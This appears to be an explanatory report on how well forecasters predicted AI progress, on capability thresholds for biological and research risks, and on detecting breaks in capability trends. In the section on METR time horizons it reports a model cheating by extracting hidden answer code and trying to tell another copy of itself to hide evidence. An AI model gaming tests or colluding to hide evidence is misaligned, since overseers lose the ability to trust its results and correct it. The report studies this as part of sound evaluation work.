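| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
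| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts were mostly accurate on test scores, and the errors included both overestimates and underestimates. Some participants underestimated Cybench scores because they did not extend the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous. Extending a trend would still have underestimated revenue. Many participants assumed revenue would grow two to three times a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew 4.8 times.

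The survey's questions followed the outlook behind the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI automates its own research. On RE-Bench, the closest measure of that ability, progress kept pace with the median forecast. But RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real research, so a high score does not mean AI can run a research programme. Scores on software tasks and public concern rose less than participants expected. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of results gave little reason to prefer either timeline.

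Older forecasts also overestimated some aspects of AI progress, so the common claim that everyone always underestimates AI is too strong. An analyst at Open Philanthropy studied an AI tournament on Metaculus and found that forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic effects. The analyst noted that nobody else had vetted the results thoroughly. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades an older survey in which AI experts dated 32 milestones, and judges their overall sense of the pace "just right", though it admits that deciding when AI first achieved something is subjective.

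### The Millennium Prize problems

The forecasts that look worst in late 2026 concern mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters forecast when AI would solve one of these problems or substantially assist in solving one, according to LEAP (2025), a report from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

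On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that some flows do not. According to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, and the proof relies on an outside force pushing the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the problem allows such a force, but the version without one remained open.

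OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. A Lean check proves only the exact statement entered, so people still have to confirm that it is the right one. Mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn anything from it. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report from early December, adds that people have not yet verified the proof as confidently as a later AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems.

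The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the problem as having "apparently been settled". Three months later, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still refers to "claims" of a solution. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and gained general acceptance, so it cannot consider awarding the prize before late 2028. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

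The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the 5% forecast look worse. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found it with the company's Claude model. The Hindustan Times reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. No person has read the whole argument. If either proof stands, AI at least substantially assisted in solving a Millennium problem about a year after the panel gave its forecast.

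A forecaster could have reached a figure close to 5% from a base rate. Only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had an accepted solution after 26 years, a rate of about 4% a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer suggested that one solved problem was little evidence. The superforecaster answered that the question had not felt harder than others. Asking mathematicians would have helped, since one told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be solved next. The base rate also came mostly from years when AI could not do research mathematics at all.

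Some forecasters had moved further from the eventual outcome. The median date on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) moved from December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 by June 2026, and the probability of a solution before 2030 fell from 39% to 27%. Only 17 people had answered. The later date could still be right, because the question requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Other forecasters were less surprised. In November 2025 the 230 people who had answered isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) gave a 38% chance. A low forecast was right on clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, where 73 people gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025.

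The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported in June that the panel also forecast progress in the time horizons measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. Nobody can score the forecasts for the end of 2026 yet, and scoring them may be difficult even after the year ends. If the best models complete nearly all of METR's longest tasks, METR can report only a lower bound on their time horizons, and nobody could tell whether a forecast above that bound was correct.

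### One large miss or a faulty method

Some of the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten think forecasters have been unlucky once. AI abilities tend to improve together, so an unexpectedly good generation of models makes many forecasts wrong at the same time. Suppose a forecaster gives three outcomes a 10% chance each and all three happen. The probability of this is 0.1% if the outcomes are independent, which would be strong evidence of a faulty method, but it is an unremarkable 10% if they always happen together.

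The same calculation works for the 2022 tournament. If the four AI outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would give them a joint probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the forecasts allow, the joint probability would equal that of the least likely one, the Olympiad result, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. The joint probability must lie between these extremes, and the forecasts are group figures, so the results are only a rough guide.

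The four outcomes are evidence against the superforecasters even if they were as closely linked as possible. In that case, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a 2.3% chance of all four happening. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% suspicion that the superforecasters' method is biased against fast AI progress, and thinks that if it is, the chance was actually 50%. The observer's suspicion should then rise to 71%. For the experts, it should rise to only 39%.

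Errors about timing are harder to explain as bad luck. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared, so a single surprise could account for all four of its results. But the panel answered its Millennium question in 2025, after AI had reached gold level at the Olympiad, and whoever gave the 5% forecast in 2026 had seen another year of progress. People who had learned from the first surprise should have been less likely to err in the same direction.

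The other explanation is that the usual method, starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI, and that reasoning from a big idea, such as the regular improvement of models with more computing power, works better. The survey for 2025 supports only part of this. Its participants did fairly well on tests where they could extrapolate from recent scores, so past results were still useful. Base rates seem to fail mainly when AI does something for the first time, because they come from a period when AI could hardly attempt the task. However, there are few such cases, and people who compile lists of failed forecasts are more likely to notice a surprising success by AI than an unsurprising failure.

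The panel may be underestimating AI progress again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts from the panel for AI performance on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. But a quarter of the superforecasters expect AI to solve at least 60% of these problems by 2030. If they are right, the earlier misses will be harder to attribute to luck.

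### From capability to catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The results therefore do not show that people who underestimated AI's abilities also underestimate its dangers, and they give no reason to adopt the risk estimates of whoever scored best. But with only 38 questions, luck had a large effect on everyone's score and could have hidden a modest relationship.

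The tournament's report, quoted in a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, also found that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Because their forecasts were so similar, the outcomes can reveal little about which group is right about extinction.

Forecasts of catastrophe also have to estimate how likely a new ability is to lead to catastrophe, which capability questions leave out. Suppose a forecaster gives a dangerous ability a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 5% chance of leading to a catastrophe if it arrives. Ignoring other routes to catastrophe, the overall risk is 1%. If the ability arrives early, the estimate should rise to 5%. The early arrival is evidence that 20% was too low, but it doesn't show whether the 5% should have been 0.5% or 50%, because that depends on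 what people do with the ability and how well others defend against it.

Waiting will not quickly show which forecasters are right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, before the tournament, that such contests are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. If one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, the panel's median, and another gives 3%, the absence of a catastrophe by then would favor the first forecast by a factor of only 0.997/0.97, or about 1.03.

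Skill at estimating ordinary probabilities may not carry over to tiny ones. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect but noted that there had been very little research on forecasting low probabilities. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about how dangerous the world is in general.

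### Whether AI forecasters share the error

The case for trusting AIRO depends largely on AI's parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the uncertainty intervals overlap substantially. In a separate contest last spring, human professionals still beat the AI systems, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Its questions included the average price of petrol in April and the global temperature in March, for which forecasters had plenty of past data, as they did on ForecastBench.

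Astral Codex Ten reports that the best AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as have the best humans. One possible cause is copying, since ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that, as of 11 August, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had done worse than that price. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for testing 527 forecasters. If human traders underestimate AI progress, a system that stays close to their price will too.

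AI systems can also share an assumption without copying anyone's forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a system called FutureSearch for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave 7% after five minutes of research, partly because fifty years of work on vaccines for the common cold had failed. Another AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. FutureSearch called the target an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". If AI does speed up medical research that much, all three forecasts could be far too low despite their agreement.

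Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing the AI to assume fast progress does not correct for this, because the AI then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

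## Whether capability thresholds keep their meaning once crossed

To set a capability threshold, a developer has to predict how dangerous a model that reached it would be. Testing each new model only removes the need to predict when one will reach the threshold, which is difficult when progress is fast.

### From a test score to a probability of harm

To make that forecast, the developer first takes a test score as evidence of a capability, such as skill at solving problems in virology experiments. It then takes the capability as evidence that the model could help an attacker in practice. Finally, it uses the amount of help to estimate the probability of harm, such as an epidemic.

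Inferring risk from a test score relies on relationships that held in earlier cases. Virologists who can explain why an experiment failed can usually run one too, because they mostly learned the answers in a laboratory. An AI model can learn the same answers from text, so a high score is weaker evidence that it can talk a beginner through the work.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for researchers to directly measure how much AI helps people. It defines *uplift* as people's performance with AI divided by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search, so an uplift of 1 means the AI adds nothing. If people can do the task only with AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as the most serious warning.

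Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use a safer task and assume the results carry over. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that performance on the safe task explains, for example, more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. A task could pass that check and still leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

Trials with people can also take months, while new models arrive much faster. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose using data from older models to fit a formula that relates test scores to uplift, then using it to estimate the uplift from new models. Researchers would repeat the trial only as a spot check or when the estimate was worrying. The formula would be least reliable for models that help people in ways no earlier model could, which are the models it is most important for a threshold to catch.

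Uplift also depends on who is using the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most risk-management standards for AI predate general-purpose models. Safety standards usually start from a product's intended use and likely users, which are fairly clear for a medical device. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether the next user will be a student or a trained virologist, and the same answer may be useless to one and sufficient for the other.

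The last step, estimating how much harm AI's help would cause, has the least data. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases its estimate on historical cases, expert judgement and reference classes. In its scenario, AI increases the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also gives significant help with planning an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the estimate gave similar median figures, but all were highly uncertain.

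### The virology threshold

In a 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to take all three steps at once. They first estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. The participants then estimated the risk again, assuming that AI had achieved particular test results by early 2026.

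One of these results was an AI matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in experiments. Assuming AI reached this level, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, five times the baseline, and the superforecasters' answers were similar. Most participants did not expect this to happen until after 2030. The institute then tested OpenAI's o3 model with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and found that it had already matched the best team by April 2025. According to the experts' conditional forecast, the risk was therefore already 1.5%.

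The 1.5% is hard to accept given another of the experts' answers. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. A test score is only indirect evidence of that ability, so it should raise the estimate by less. If the score made it 50% likely that AI had the ability, and the risk otherwise stayed at 0.3%, the overall risk would be about 0.8%. Even if the score made the ability certain, the risk would be 1.25%, which is still below 1.5%.

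The gap between 1.5% and 1.25% is small enough to be noise. The experts may also have been thinking of other viruses or more skilled attackers. Or they may have taken such an early score as a sign that AI was advancing very fast in general, in which case the 1.5% partly reflects other changes they expected alongside such fast progress.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit research group, tested whether AI's knowledge of biology helps beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.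 The researchers gave them goals and an inventory of materials but no instructions.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The AI group could use models with their safety filters off, including o3, the model that had matched the top virologists.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the interval corresponds to a rate of 1.6% to 17% with AI. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

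The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if it tripled them.

After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the data from the three core tasks and two simpler ones (measuring small volumes of liquid and RNA). This analysis suggests that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group grew their cells about six days sooner, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

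The exception was the last step of assembling DNA, where the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. One difficult step can keep completion rates low even if models help with all the others, as can also happen in the simulated network attack that the UK AI Security Institute uses. If newer models no longer make these mistakes, completion rates could rise quickly. But other results from the trial suggest slower change. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and people who used AI more were no better at growing cells.

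Because o3 was available in the trial, the two results together provide substantial evidence about whether a high test score translates into practical help. o3 matched top virologists on a written test, but access to it and similar models did not make beginners dramatically better at laboratory work. The trial makes a fivefold uplift very unlikely for these participants and models, though a twofold uplift remains quite possible. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about.

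The results are much less informative about trained biologists, who can tell when an answer is wrong and ask better questions. The participants also had an easier job than an attacker would, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

In a study by Scale Labs, SecureBio and university researchers, novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several computer-based biosecurity tests. Crossing a threshold based on those tests would suggest that AI can replace years of training, but the laboratory trial suggests that much of that training is in things the tests leave out.

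### How forecasters read the trial

Thirty superforecasters, thirty biosecurity experts and seventeen virologists predicted the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports median forecasts of 12% completion without AI and 27% with it. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

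The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI. If the true completion rate had been 27%, as they predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Their forecast of 12% for the internet group could have been right, since that rate would have produced five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The two forecasts imply an uplift of 2.25 (27% divided by 12%), which is inside the trial's interval, so the trial was too small to show that they were wrong about the uplift.

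Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters, now knowing the results, again estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that kills 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change is small compared with the disagreement in the first survey, in which a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

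Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, months after o3 had matched the top virologists, so the condition in the earlier study had already been met. If the new forecasters had agreed with the earlier experts about what the score meant, their median in the first survey should have been around 1.5%. It was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' baseline, although the new question covered a slightly wider range of outbreaks. The two groups contained different people, and the later forecasters may have been counting on safeguards. Even so, the higher estimate attached to the threshold seems to have disappeared once a model crossed it.

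Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if the trial were repeated with newer models and showed a larger benefit. The table lists those answers alongside those from the 2025 study and the bioterrorism report. The last row covers only attacks by a lone terrorist, so its baseline is lower.

| Assumed result | Annual risk without it | Annual risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
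| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and checks on DNA orders | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 25% of novices with AI complete the core tasks | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 50% of novices with AI complete the core tasks | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| AI enables 10 percentage points more undergraduates to make a virus | 0.1% | 0.6% |

These estimates differ on how much extra skill raises the risk. In the last row, a 10-point rise in the share of capable people multiplies the risk by six, while in the fourth row a 20-point rise only about doubles it. The scenarios involve different skills and attackers, so both estimates could be right. But they would give a developer very different capability thresholds for the same level of risk.

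The median forecaster expected that if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, 7% of the AI group would succeed, rising to 11% in 2030. Half the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77, but the four successes in the original trial are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 13%. Forecasters who had underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory may have relied too heavily on the first measurement they had.

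### When a test runs out of hard tasks

The virology test also can no longer distinguish between models that have all beaten the top human team. METR's time horizons, which it estimates by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, have a similar problem. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. The Decoder counts only five that would take 16 hours or more, so solving one more changes the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this set.

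When few hard tasks remain, time-horizon estimates depend more on the analyst's choices. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less. In June, the decision about how to treat cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mattered far more. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

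| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

If a developer had set a threshold at a 40-hour working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it by the first method and above it by the other two. None of the methods is obviously right. When a model steals the answer, we don't learn whether it could have done the task. And a developer worried about cyberattacks would also want to measure how good the model is at getting into hidden files.

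METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was reasonable on the evidence available, but a threshold test is supposed to catch a model that departs from the trend, and it cannot do so if evaluators use the trend to interpret the result.

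METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, since this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But it said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence, so fewer reported incidents could mean that later models had learned to avoid detection.

METR has since extended its set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November update, adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. The new set therefore seems to cover the range where the old one failed, at least for tasks whose answers a computer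 can check.

METR also added tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A developer worried about automated research would have to decide which kind of task matters more, because a model could be far past a threshold based on one kind and still far short of a threshold based on the other.

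In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that automatically scored tests favour tidy problems and so exaggerate what AI can do at work. He cites OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. As in the biology trial, models did better on the test than in the setting it was meant to represent.

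### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

A developer with inconclusive results can wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold, or add safeguards until it has proof that the model hasn't. In the biology trial, this choice would matter if the threshold were a twofold uplift, because the interval extends from well below 2 to above it. A developer waiting for proof would do nothing, while one that wanted to rule out a twofold uplift would add safeguards. If the threshold were a fivefold uplift, neither would add safeguards.

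OpenAI took the cautious approach to cyberattack capabilities. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the highest level in its safety framework. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

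Crossing the threshold therefore changed the question from what the model could do to whether the restrictions would hold. Critical is also the framework's highest level, so a much more dangerous successor would receive the same label.

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold. Both can be true because a model could help a well-funded group make a known weapon without being able to help it invent one. But nobody has a record of AI-assisted novel weapons that could be used to check where the second ability begins, so the judgement about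 the higher threshold relies more heavily on experts.

Even a correct decision by one company can address only part of the risk. The experts in the 2025 study thought that safeguards would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. Those safeguards combined protections against misuse of AI models with laws requiring DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. A developer that crosses a threshold can protect its own models against misuse, but it can't pass a law or control what its competitors release.

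### Anthropic's research threshold

The most recent dispute is about a threshold for the speed of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises this threshold from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automated research could plausibly explain the increase.

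In an August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, though not yet doubling its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less definite private version of the report. The central estimate in that version was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

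METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of mid-July, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning should come before the danger. The public would therefore learn little about the current level of risk from news that a model had crossed the threshold.

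METR published a separate study of Anthropic's progress on the same day. Its main estimate, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though with significant uncertainty.

An interval this wide makes a threshold of exactly 2 hard to apply. If later estimates had the same proportional uncertainty, the central figure would have to reach about 2.5 for the whole interval to be above 2, or fall below about 1.4 for the whole interval to be below 2. Anywhere between those figures, the estimate would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic and a critic could each say that the other had not proved its case.

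METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's rule uses a baseline from before AI contributed much. If AI was already speeding up research during 2025, the rate in the rule's baseline period was probably lower, and the ratio the rule calls for would be higher than 1.9. METR's main conclusion is also about well-specified tasks, whereas the rule covers capabilities overall, and progress may be slower on work that requires judgement.

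Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its filings before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster. He promised a further report on where the company stands against its own policy. Cotra had not seen the removed evidence, so if that report's conclusion differs from hers, readers may be unable to tell whether the difference comes from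 the evidence or from a different reading of the rule.

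## Whether a transition can be detected in time

Anthropic's research threshold depends on a change in a trend, so the company can apply it only if someone can tell that the trend has changed. Forecasters who rely on the record of past systems likewise need to know when that record is about to stop applying, or at least find out soon afterwards. How hard this is depends partly on whether AI abilities really change abruptly.

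### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues compared the accuracy of language models of different sizes, including GPT-3 and PaLM. On tasks such as arithmetic and translation, accuracy often rose abruptly instead of steadily as models got larger. They called these gains *emergent abilities*, meaning abilities that forecasters could not have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, but they did not determine the cause.

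Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. A test that gives no credit for a partly correct answer can show a sudden gain while the underlying skill improves steadily, as with the simulated 32-step network attack. When they plotted performance on continuous measures, most of the curves were smooth. Hong and Hong (2025) report in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* that Schaeffer et al. accepted that some real jumps might exist.

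Forecasters may get earlier warning of a jump in an AI system's abilities by tracking a continuous score, which gives partial credit, as well as an all-or-nothing score. If the continuous score rises for two years before the all-or-nothing score jumps, anyone tracking it has two years' notice. The jump can still matter even when the scoring method explains it, because a cyberattack also either succeeds or fails.

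Other research has found abrupt changes that scoring does not easily explain. These occur while a single model trains, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes. In *grokking*, a small network memorises its training examples, does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then quickly becomes accurate on them. Researchers who looked inside such networks found that the structures needed to apply the general rule formed gradually while accuracy on new examples stayed flat.

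Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found a sharp change even on a continuous measure, which gives partial credit. Howe tested copies of the public Pythia language models saved at different points in training, measuring how much better they predicted a random sequence the second time it appeared. After about 1.1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, the repetition raised the probability of the correct token by only about 2%. In the next saved copy, at about 2.1 billion tokens, it raised that probability roughly 16,000-fold. The change may have been gradual between the two copies.

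Hong and Hong's own experiment is weaker evidence. They trained a tiny model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and found a point at which its output changed from fragments to recognisable words. Several statistics shifted together at that point, while the usual measure of training progress showed nothing unusual. However, some of those statistics depend on counting correct words, and a word with one wrong letter does not count, so the scoring may have made the change look more abrupt.

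The way abilities are scored therefore explains many of the jumps between models, but some jumps during training appear to be real, at least in small models. Neither result shows how the largest models would acquire a dangerous ability, so forecasters have reason to look for ways of detecting an abrupt change.

### Finding a break in a trend

*Change-point analysis* estimates whether and when a trend changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies it to the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers kept only the models that set a new record, which left 17 data points between December 2021 and December 2025. They fitted two straight lines that met at a possible break date, repeated this for 5,000 dates, and chose the date with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 points a year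 after it.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers penalised the more complicated model. The evidence still favoured a break over a single straight line by a factor of 5.7, enough to raise even odds to about 85% confidence. They were much less sure of the break's date and size. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the new rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one.

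Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first such models, on 12 September 2024, after that interval had ended. The mismatch may come from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought a one-off gain of three points as well as a faster trend, the best-fitting lines would meet in April, about five months too early.

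Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed separate, unconnected trends for reasoning models and other models. It compared eight types of curve by fitting each to early results and checking its predictions of later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and separate trends did best across those three. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

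The fourth measure, from an unusual machine learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Progress may not have accelerated as much in other areas.

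Several accelerating curves fitted the data about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. The curves it tried ranged from slight acceleration to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Such curves can look alike over three years of data but give very different forecasts.

### How long confirmation takes

The delay arises partly because the trends diverged gradually and new data arrived slowly. By Epoch AI's figures, the new trend rose above the old one by about 7.1 more points each year. Record-setting models appeared about every three months on average. The table shows how much evidence would have accumulated after the estimated break.

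| Time since the break | Gap between the two trends | New record-setting models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 points | 1 |
| 6 months | 3.6 points | 2 |
| 12 months | 7.1 points | 4 |
| 20 months | 11.9 points | 7 |

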